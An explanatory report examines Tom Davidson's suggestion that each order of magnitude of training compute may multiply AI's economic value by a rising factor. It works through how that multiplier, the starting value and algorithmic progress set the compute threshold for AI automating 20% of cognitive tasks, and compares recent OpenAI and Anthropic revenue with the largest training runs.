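# Value-add per order of magnitude of training compute, and the compute threshold for transformative AI

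## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers have increased it about fivefold a year since 2020, and models trained with more compute have been able to do more paid work. Forecasters use this relationship to estimate how much compute it would take to produce AI that could do a large share of the world's work. Their estimates depend on how fast the economic value of AI grows with training compute. For example, if a tenfold increase in compute doubles AI's value, they need to know whether the next tenfold increase would also double it or raise it by more.

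Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, raised the possibility that later increases in training compute add more value than earlier ones. He did so in a footnote to the full version of *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his report on how quickly AI might go from doing some human work to nearly all of it. If he is right, AI would reach a given economic value with less compute than a steady doubling implies.

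### Training compute and effective compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training FLOP is the total number of operations used to train a model. These totals are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. The largest run that Davidson knew of in July 2022, which he believed to be Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of such figures, gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, which is a little over two OOMs more. Developers often don't publish the number, so larger runs may exist.

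Training FLOP misses one source of progress, which is that developers learn to get more out of each operation. Davidson therefore works with effective compute, which credits better algorithms as if they were extra FLOP. It is the product of three quantities:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Algorithmic efficiency is relative to a base year, 2020 in Davidson's report. If one FLOP with today's algorithms achieves as much as ten FLOP with 2020 algorithms, algorithmic efficiency is 10.

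For example, suppose a developer in 2020 spends $10 million on a training run, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The run uses 10²⁴ FLOP, and its effective compute is also 10²⁴, since 2020 is the base year. Some years later the developer spends $40 million on chips that do 2.5 times as much work per dollar, and its algorithms need only a third of the FLOP for the same result. Training FLOP has grown by a factor of 4 × 2.5 = 10, or one OOM. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30, or about 1.5 OOMs, of which spending contributes 0.6, hardware 0.4 and algorithms 0.5.

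According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates roughly match the fivefold yearly growth in training FLOP that Epoch observes. Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and attributes much of the gain to better training data.

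Multiplying the three factors also assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale, and there is some evidence that it does not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the size of the effect at 10²⁶ FLOP is unknown. If the effect persists, some apparent algorithmic progress is really a return to scale, and crediting all of it to algorithms would understate the gain from another OOM of training FLOP.

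### Measuring how much work AI can do

Saying that AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work requires a list of tasks and a weight for each. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. By this definition, a plumber does cognitive work when looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it, but not when turning the wrench. The weight of a task is the money people earned doing it in 2020, as a share of all earnings.

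Weighting by money gives different results from weighting by hours. Suppose an economy has two people who each work 2,000 hours a year. A clerk earns $20 an hour and does only data entry, while a lawyer earns $100 an hour and does none. Data entry takes up half the hours worked but earns $40,000 of the $240,000 total, so its weight by money is one sixth. Fixing the weights at their 2020 values keeps the measure from shifting as AI changes the prices of different kinds of work, but it also leaves out tasks that people have invented since. Davidson concedes that the share of tasks AI can perform will be hard to measure in practice.

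He says that AI can "readily perform" a task if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and reorganise their workflows so that the AI could do it, and if they could finish those changes within a year by making them a priority. An AI that writes good presentations, but only from a plan in a special format that takes longer to prepare than the presentation itself, does not meet this definition. AI can readily automate a task only if there is also enough computing capacity to run as many copies as it would take to replace everyone who does the task.

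The word "readily" distinguishes between two measures of what AI is worth. Realised value-add is what AI contributes to the economy each year as people now use it. Potential value-add is what it would contribute if organisations deployed it wherever doing so was profitable. In 2023 Davidson cited estimates of the AI market of between $10 billion and $100 billion a year, which is a rough measure of realised value-add. His milestones refer to potential value-add. The two can differ greatly because new technologies typically take decades to show up in economic growth, workers may resist being replaced, and organisations may be slow to trust AI with decisions. Nobody observes potential value-add directly, and revenue is only indirect evidence of it.

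### Three thresholds

The 20% threshold is the training compute at which AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. World GDP is roughly $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so a fifth of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year. Davidson calls the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, might be enough to reach 5%, and AI might already be transforming the economy at 50%.

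The full-automation requirement is the training compute at which AI could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks. Davidson calls such AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). The FLOP gap is the distance between the 20% threshold and the full-automation requirement. He estimates it at about four OOMs of effective compute and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by the tasks it can do. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He meant the term to include systems that don't match people at everything. According to Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most readers imagined too small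 a transition because they had in mind the much smaller changes called a "fourth industrial revolution". Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting work Davidson's report extends, quantified the definition in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), describing transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster.

The 20% threshold is a level of output, $10 trillion a year, while transformative AI is defined by a rate of growth. World GDP grows at about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration means roughly 30%. An extra $10 trillion of annual output, if it arrived over ten years, would add about one percentage point to annual growth. A simplified version of Davidson's growth model allows for more, up to a doubling of GDP when AI automates 20% of tasks, because the AI would soon produce more than the people it replaced. A doubling would add about seven points to annual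 growth if it took ten years, and about 26 if it took three, which is close to the transformative rate. Whether AI is transformative in this sense therefore depends as much on how fast it is deployed as on what it can do.

Davidson also assumes that AGI takes about one OOM more compute than transformative AI, because he thinks it is harder to build. His best guesses therefore put transformative AI three OOMs above the 20% threshold, and full automation one OOM above transformative AI. All three numbers are very uncertain.

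### Davidson's report and its footnote

Davidson is now a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought and has worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. His 2023 report estimated "takeoff speed", the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The median in his simulations was about three years. To estimate takeoff speed, he needed the size of the FLOP gap, which required some idea of where the gap begins.

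The full report discusses eight considerations that bear on the gap, including the relation between brain size and ability in animals and the practical difficulty of automating only part of a job. Another is how far the AI of 2022 was from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work. Davidson gave this a weight of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and made two arguments about it. One was his impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2. The other, which he described as "rough-and-ready", naively extrapolated recent trends in AI's value-add and in the size of training runs, with each doubling of value-add taking about one OOM. It gave a minimum of about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the 20% threshold.

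The footnote is attached to that last figure. In it, Davidson names two adjustments that would raise the minimum, a lower starting value for AI and an allowance for software progress. He also names one that would reduce it, which is that "value-add per OOM of training FLOP may rise". He gives no argument or number for the rise. Elsewhere he lists how value-add changes with model size among the questions he has left open.

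The extrapolation had little effect on the conclusions of his own report. It set a lower bound, and his best guess for the 20% threshold, 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms, is far above that bound, so lowering the bound somewhat would not change his main result. The footnote matters much more to anyone who treats the extrapolation as an estimate of the threshold itself, which is natural now that AI has substantial revenue to extrapolate from.

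### Rising dollars and a rising multiplier

"Value-add per OOM may rise" could mean that each OOM adds more dollars than the last, or that each OOM multiplies value-add by a larger factor than the last. We call this factor the value multiplier, *m*. If *m* = 2, one more OOM of training compute doubles yearly value-add.

If AI is currently worth *V* dollars a year and the next OOM multiplies that by *m*, that OOM adds (*m* − 1) × *V* dollars. Since *V* is then larger, a constant *m* greater than 1 means that every OOM adds more dollars than the one before. The table shows an AI industry worth $100 billion a year going through three more OOMs, with the multiplier constant, rising or falling.

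| Multiplier at each successive OOM | Value-add per year ($ billion) | Dollars added by each OOM ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 2, 2, 2 | 100, 200, 400, 800 | 100, 200, 400 |
| Rising: 2, 2.5, 3 | 100, 200, 500, 1,500 | 100, 300, 1,000 |
| Falling: 2, 1.75, 1.5 | 100, 200, 350, 525 | 100, 150, 175 |

The dollars added per OOM go up in every row, even where the multiplier falls. If one OOM has multiplier *m*₁ and the next has *m*₂, the second adds more dollars whenever *m*₂ is greater than 2 − 1/*m*₁. For example, if *m*₁ is 2, *m*₂ only has to be above 1.5. So if a company's newest model adds more revenue than its previous one did, that is very weak evidence about whether *m* is rising.

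In Davidson's extrapolation, value-add doubles with each OOM, so the rise in dollars is already included. His footnote would reduce the estimate only if it means that *m* itself rises.

The measured value of *m* depends on which measures of compute and value-add are used. In the example above, training FLOP grew by one OOM while effective compute grew by about 1.5. If value-add doubled over the same period, *m* is 2 per OOM of training FLOP but only about 1.6 per OOM of effective compute. Value-add can also be measured as potential or realised. Suppose that an OOM doubles AI's potential value-add, and that over the same period organisations go from exploiting a tenth of that potential to a fifth. Realised value-add then quadruples, so an estimate of *m* based on revenue would be 4, with half of the growth (in OOMs) coming from adoption.

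Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has in effect claimed that the multiplier *m* rises. In *Three Observations* (2025), he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each OOM of resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He also wrote that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". If value were exponential in intelligence, each OOM would multiply value by the same factor and *m* would be constant. Super-exponential growth means that the factor increases with each OOM. Altman gave no figures to support this, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in his conclusion that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future. His "resources" also include data and the compute used to run a model after training, so his claim is not about training FLOP alone.

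## How does value-add per order of magnitude set a compute threshold?

If we know what AI is worth now, what it would be worth at the threshold, and how much each order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute multiplies its value, we can calculate how many OOMs remain. Davidson did this in a few lines of the *Takeoff speeds report*, with most of the working in footnotes.

### Davidson's calculation

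Davidson used market estimates suggesting that AI's value-add was doubling about every two years. The largest training runs grew by about one OOM in that time, according to Epoch AI's data. Each OOM of training FLOP therefore went with one doubling of value-add, so *m* = 2. The figure for value-add growth is weak because it rests on four published estimates of the size of the AI market, and Davidson said he didn't know how reliable they were or understand their methods.

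As a starting point, he took the largest training run he knew of in July 2022, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and supposed that the AI of that time could readily add $500 billion a year to the economy. That is 1% of the roughly $50 trillion the world's workers earn each year, and the 20% threshold is $10 trillion.

AI's value-add therefore has to grow by a factor of 20. Each doubling takes one OOM of compute, so four doublings multiply value-add by 16, to $8 trillion, and raise training compute to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson doesn't show how he gets from the factor of 20 to a compute threshold, but his published figure is "more than 3 × 10²⁸", so he probably rounded down to four doublings. The full factor of 20 takes about 4.32 doublings, which gives 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

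A lower starting value and an allowance for algorithmic progress would both raise Davidson's figure, while any rise in the multiplier would lower it. The figure is a true minimum only if the first two effects together outweigh the third. His starting value is generous, at five times the highest market estimate he cited.

The growth rate and the starting value are also mismatched. The growth rate comes from market estimates of customer spending, which is closer to realised value-add, while the $500 billion is a guess at potential value-add. Combining them is valid only if realised and potential value-add grow at the same rate. If AI's potential value-add was growing faster than its sales in those years, *m* was higher than 2.

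The dollar values are rough too. Davidson calls $10 trillion a bit aggressive, since many tasks are partly physical, but adds that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced. Elsewhere in the report, he puts the gain from automating 20% of cognitive tasks at about $20 trillion. He reasons that workers would move to the remaining 80% of tasks, giving each 100/80 = 1.25 times as many people, and that GDP would rise by 25% if capital grew in step. He thinks this could be too high by a factor of two, because it ignores non-cognitive work, or too low by a similar factor, because AI would do the automated tasks better and in larger volumes.

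If the target is $20 trillion and the starting value stays at $500 billion, the threshold rises by a full order of magnitude. But the reasoning that raises the target also raises the starting value. Automating 1% of tasks would raise GDP by about 1%, or $1 trillion, so the ratio of target to starting value is about 25 instead of 20, and the threshold only doubles. The choice of method matters little if both values are estimated the same way, but it matters more if the starting value comes from revenue and the target comes from GDP.

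### The formula

Call the current value-add V₀, the target V* and the largest current training run C₀. After *n* more OOMs, value-add is V₀ × *m*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the target and solving for *n* gives:

n = ln(V* / V₀) / ln(m)

threshold = C₀ × 10ⁿ

With Davidson's inputs, *n* = ln(20) / ln(2) ≈ 4.32. The table applies the formula to other multipliers, with a starting point of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a target of $10 trillion a year. The last two columns use a starting value of $50 billion, within the range of the market estimates.

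| Multiplier *m* | OOMs needed from $500 billion | Threshold (FLOP) | OOMs needed from $50 billion | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 × 10³¹ | 13.1 | 3.5 × 10³⁷ |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 7.6 | 1.3 × 10³² |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.8 | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| 10 | 1.3 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 | 6.0 × 10²⁶ |

At *m* = 10, value-add grows in proportion to compute, so 20 times the value takes 20 times the FLOP. At lower *m*, compute has to grow faster than value, and extremely so as *m* approaches 1. Starting from $500 billion, going from *m* = 2 to *m* = 3 lowers the threshold by 1.6 OOMs, while going from 5 to 10 lowers it by only 0.6. Small errors in *m* therefore change the threshold most at the low end, where Davidson's estimate is.

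His estimate of *m* also depends on how fast training compute was growing. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI observes, training FLOP rises by 1.4 OOMs in two years instead of one OOM. If value-add still doubled every two years, each OOM would multiply it by only about 1.64, and the threshold would be about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 50 times the threshold at *m* = 2.

The date at which AI would reach the threshold doesn't change, though. Value-add that doubles every two years takes 8.6 years to grow by a factor of 20, so it goes from $500 billion in mid-2022 to $10 trillion in early 2031 however fast training runs grow. If compute grows faster, developers will just have used more of it by then. A lower compute threshold therefore doesn't by itself mean that AI gets there sooner, but it does if developers would have kept scaling at the same pace anyway, because a higher *m* then means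 that value-add grows faster each year.

### If the multiplier rises or falls

Suppose the multiplier rises by half with each OOM, so that the next three OOMs multiply value-add by 2, 3 and 4.5. Starting from $500 billion, value-add goes to $1 trillion, then $3 trillion, then $13.5 trillion. It passes $10 trillion during the third OOM, and the formula puts this point 0.8 of the way through (ln(10/3) / ln(4.5) = 0.8). The threshold is therefore 2.8 OOMs away, at 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

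This threshold is 1.5 OOMs lower than with constant doubling, or about 33 times less compute. A constant multiplier of 2.9 would give the same threshold. The first OOM is the same as with constant doubling, so a forecaster who had seen only that OOM could not tell the two cases apart.

A falling multiplier can move the threshold much further than a rising one, which can't bring it below the compute of the starting run. If the multipliers are 2, 1.75 and then 1.5 for every later OOM, the threshold is 6.3 OOMs away, at 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If the gain halves with each OOM, giving multipliers of 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, their product never exceeds 4.8. AI's value-add would then level off at about $2.4 trillion a year, and no amount of training compute would reach the 20% threshold.

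### The starting value matters most

Davidson's threshold depends most on the starting value. If AI's value-add starts at $50 billion instead of $500 billion, with *m* = 2, it has to grow by a factor of 200. That takes 7.6 OOMs and raises the threshold about 2,000-fold, to 1.3 × 10³² FLOP. Davidson cites an estimate by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that all the world's processors in 2022, phones included, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. At that rate, they would have needed about 650 years to reach the threshold.

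The threshold is more sensitive to the starting value V₀ when the multiplier *m* is lower. A tenfold error in V₀ moves the threshold by 1 / log₁₀(*m*) OOMs, which is 3.3 OOMs at *m* = 2, 2.1 at *m* = 3 and 1 at *m* = 10. People who think the multiplier is low therefore need a more precise estimate of what AI was worth in 2022.

By contrast, an error in the compute of the starting run changes the threshold by the same factor. Davidson gives 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one place and 2 × 10²⁴ in another for what appears to be the same run, and using the lower number moves the threshold only from 6.3 × 10²⁸ to 4.2 × 10²⁸. Such figures are usually estimates. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) describes two methods Epoch AI uses when developers don't publish the number. One multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the speed of each chip and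 the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. The other counts about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) processed in training, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If such an estimate were off by a factor of three, the threshold would move by only about half an OOM.

A lower starting value raises the compute threshold, while a rising multiplier lowers it, and in the examples here the two effects happen to cancel. If value-add starts at $50 billion and is multiplied by 2 for the first OOM, 3 for the second and 4.5 for each later one, it reaches $10 trillion after 4.3 OOMs, at 6.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Starting at $500 billion and doubling with every OOM gives almost exactly the same threshold. So a rising multiplier doesn't necessarily make Davidson's figure too high. If AI could readily add only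 $50 billion a year in 2022, the multiplier has to rise about this much to keep the threshold where he put it.

### Counting algorithmic progress

Davidson states his minimum in FLOP with 2020 algorithms, but the trend behind it is in training FLOP, and a developer crossing the threshold in 2031 would use 2031 algorithms. To convert, we multiply the training FLOP of the run that crosses the threshold by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. With *m* = 2, value-add reaches $10 trillion about 10.6 years after mid-2020, so the gain compounds over about a decade and the result depends heavily on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress.

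In the Ajeya Cotra forecasts that Davidson built on, efficiency doubled every two to three years. More recent estimates are much higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated growth of about threefold a year by taking the fall in the price of running models of a given quality and removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside an earlier Epoch AI estimate, in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's more recent best guess, as the previous section noted, is tenfold a year.

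| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Total gain from mid-2020 to early 2031 | 20% threshold in FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (doubling every 2.5 years) | 19 | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| 3-fold | 120,000 | 7.5 × 10³³ |
| 4-fold | 2.5 million | 1.6 × 10³⁵ |
| 10-fold | 44 billion | 2.7 × 10³⁹ |

Every row describes the same training run, one of 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2031. Counting algorithmic progress changes the threshold's unit without delaying it, which matters because most forecasts, including Davidson's best guess of 10³² for the 20% threshold, are in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Comparing his 10³² directly with the extrapolated 6.3 × 10²⁸ makes the extrapolation look far more optimistic than his forecast. Converted to his unit at the rates of algorithmic progress that researchers now estimate, the extrapolated threshold is higher than his.

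At tenfold a year it is even higher than the 10³⁶ that Davidson takes as the full-automation requirement, which makes no sense, since a fifth of the tasks can't need more compute than all of them. Some input has to give. Either algorithms won't improve tenfold a year for a whole decade, or value-add grows faster than Davidson assumed, or the full-automation requirement is too low. (Fixing that requirement first, as some forecasters do, puts a ceiling on the threshold from the start.)

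Estimates of algorithmic progress go higher still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on an index of model capabilities. It tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of capability, and finds that this fell by a weighted average of 1.76 OOMs a year. This measures how quickly later developers match an existing capability, which is probably easier than reaching it first. Compounding this rate over a decade would put the threshold near 10⁴⁷ FLOP, a number with no practical meaning.

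The multiplier has to be converted as well. At threefold a year, a multiplier of 2 per OOM of training FLOP is only about 1.4 per OOM of effective compute. Using a multiplier measured on one scale in a calculation on the other can change the answer by several OOMs.

### Runs that have passed the lowest thresholds

Since 2022 the largest training runs have grown well past some of the thresholds in the first table. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly 10²⁷ for OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. The Astra figure is about twice the one for Grok 4 and, according to Info Data, is based on Epoch AI's estimates. The post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

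A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is about 2.5 OOMs above Davidson's starting point. This exceeds the thresholds for *m* = 5 and *m* = 10 from a starting value of $500 billion, and the threshold for *m* = 10 from $50 billion. Running the formula forwards from 2022 gives the value that each pair of inputs implies AI could readily add today. The percentages are shares of the $50 trillion a year that workers earn.

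| Multiplier *m* | Implied value-add now, from $500 billion in 2022 | Implied value-add now, from $50 billion in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.9 trillion (6%) | $0.3 trillion (0.6%) |
| 3 | $8 trillion (16%) | $0.8 trillion (1.6%) |
| 5 | $29 trillion (58%) | $2.9 trillion (6%) |
| 10 | $167 trillion (over 300%) | $17 trillion (33%) |

The pair *m* = 10 and $500 billion is impossible, because it implies that AI could already replace more than three times all the paid work in the world. With *m* = 5 and $500 billion, AI could already replace more than half of it. Since "readily" means profitably and within a year, this second pair would imply that organisations are passing up about $29 trillion a year that they could start collecting in 2027 if they made it a priority. Organisations are slow to adopt new technology, but it's hard to believe they are that slow.

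This rules out combinations of a multiplier and a starting value, not multipliers on their own. A multiplier of 5 is implausible if AI was worth $500 billion in 2022, but starting from $50 billion it gives only $2.9 trillion, the same as a multiplier of 2 starting from $500 billion. So someone who believes the multiplier has been high can keep that belief by accepting that AI was worth less in 2022.

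Starting from $500 billion, the thresholds for *m* = 3 (1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP) and for the rising multiplier (1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP) are only slightly beyond the largest runs of 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which would pass both thresholds but fall short of the 6.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for constant doubling. If AI trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is still far from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work, either the multiplier didn't rise as assumed or the starting value was below $500 billion.

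Any such test assumes that training FLOP is a good guide to what a model can do, but this sometimes fails from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the drop in compute between those two OpenAI models to a shift toward post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. Extra compute had better returns there, but OpenAI couldn't yet scale post-training up to GPT-4.5's total training compute. If the newer model was worth more, value-add rose while training FLOP fell, and the formula gives no meaningful multiplier for that step. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research compute went from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The multiplier is therefore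 meaningful only as a trend across several generations of models, and with 2026 revenue in place of the guessed $500 billion, there are now several generations to fit it to.

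## What has happened to AI revenue as training compute has grown?

Forecasters can now use the sales of the companies that train the largest models instead of the market-size reports behind Davidson's multiplier of 2. Epoch AI collects these sales figures from company statements and press reports. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 before listing on the stock market. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

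### The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic

Most published figures are for annualised revenue, also called the run rate, which is a company's sales over a recent period, often a month, scaled up to a year. If a company sold $1 billion in December, its annualised revenue is $12 billion, even if it sold only $5 billion over the whole year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is far above the revenue recorded for the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, twice the revenue it recorded for that year.

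You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, add the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic together.

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Yearly growth rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5-fold |

Combined revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in roughly the first seven months of 2026, or 7.5-fold at a yearly rate. The total is more informative than either company's own figures because Anthropic grew partly by overtaking OpenAI, and adding the two cancels out any customers who moved between them. Epoch AI estimated that after each company reached $1 billion in revenue, Anthropic grew about tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold.

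OpenAI and Anthropic also account for most of the market. The research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, estimates that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of the two companies' combined revenue.

The latest run rates are $81 billion for Anthropic on 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026) and $50 billion for OpenAI at the end of November (The Standard, *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*). They add up to about $131 billion, but they don't measure the same thing.

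### Two ways of counting a sale

Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 this way, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Accounting rules allow both methods.

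This difference produced a large error in 2026. The press reported in September that OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, but in October the figure turned out to be $50 billion. According to Business Today, investors had started from $40 billion in August and applied the 70% growth that OpenAI later told them about. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Reportedly Trails Prior Expectations By $20B* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the $40 billion had already been raised to match Anthropic's way of counting.

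You and Bye also put OpenAI at just over $40 billion, so their August total probably includes the adjustment, while their earlier totals probably don't. If OpenAI's revenue grew by 70% to reach $50 billion, it was about $29 billion in August by OpenAI's own method. The combined figure would then be $94 billion instead of $105 billion, and growth in 2026 would be about 6.3-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold, which is still faster than in 2025. The adjustment hardly affects the compute threshold, though, since counting OpenAI at $70 billion in the latest total would lower the threshold by only 0.2 OOMs at a multiplier of 2.

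Growth slowed over the course of 2026. You and Bye note that combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, to around $55 billion, and then took about four months to double again. Between the end of July and the end of October, Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace of 2.4-fold a year. OpenAI's run rate was the same at the end of November as at the end of September, which people familiar with the matter largely blamed on a weak debut for its GPT-6.2 model. The two companies' combined revenue has grown at a pace of 2.4-fold to 3.8-fold a year since August, depending on which August figure is right. Three months is a short period, and The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that both companies have cut prices on some models.

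### The largest training runs

If training FLOP grew steadily at Epoch AI's rate of fivefold (0.7 OOMs) a year, the growth rates in the first table give revenue multipliers per OOM of about 5 for 2024, 9 for 2025 and 18 for the first part of 2026. In 2024, revenue grew 3.1-fold over 0.7 OOMs, and 3.1 to the power of 1/0.7 is about 5. These multipliers would strongly support Davidson's footnote, but the fivefold rate is an average since 2020 and the largest runs have grown in jumps, so we need to compare revenue with the runs themselves.

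Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table below gives the largest run at each date, among all developers and among the two companies whose revenue we count. The 2026 figure comes from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*.

| Date | Largest run by any developer | Largest run by OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 5 × 10²⁵ (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4 Turbo) |
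| Start of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4o) |
| Start of 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ (xAI's Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (Claude Opus 4) |
| August 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (probably Mythos 5) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (probably Mythos 5) |

No model is known to have exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute during 2024. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, which used about nine times as much compute as Gemini. Dividing the revenue growth by these jumps in compute gives very different multipliers.

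| Period | Revenue growth | *m* if compute grew fivefold a year | *m* using the largest run by any developer | *m* using the largest run by OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1-fold | 5 | undefined (no growth) | over 100 |
| 2025 | 4.6-fold | 9 | 4.6 | 13 |
| January to August 2026 | 3.5-fold | 18 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Whole period | 50-fold | 9 | 16 | 9 |

The multiplier rises in every period if we assume compute grew smoothly, but falls in every period if we use the two companies' own largest runs. The yearly figures therefore can't show whether *m* is rising, because the direction depends on which runs we count. The figure for the whole period is steadier because it doesn't depend on whether a jump in compute lands just before or just after a new year. Revenue grew 50-fold while the largest runs grew by between 1.4 and 1.8 OOMs, which gives a multiplier of roughly 9 to 16.

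That is far above Davidson's 2, but growth since August has been slower. It implies a multiplier of 3.5 to 7 if compute grows fivefold a year.

### How reliable are the compute estimates?

Epoch AI grades most of its training compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic models as "low-precision" or "speculative". Its best estimates come from published details, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Where a developer has published nothing useful, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

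Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation when answering and now include nearly all leading models. It estimates Claude Opus 4's compute by comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus 4 is larger, so it probably took more compute, somewhere between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025.

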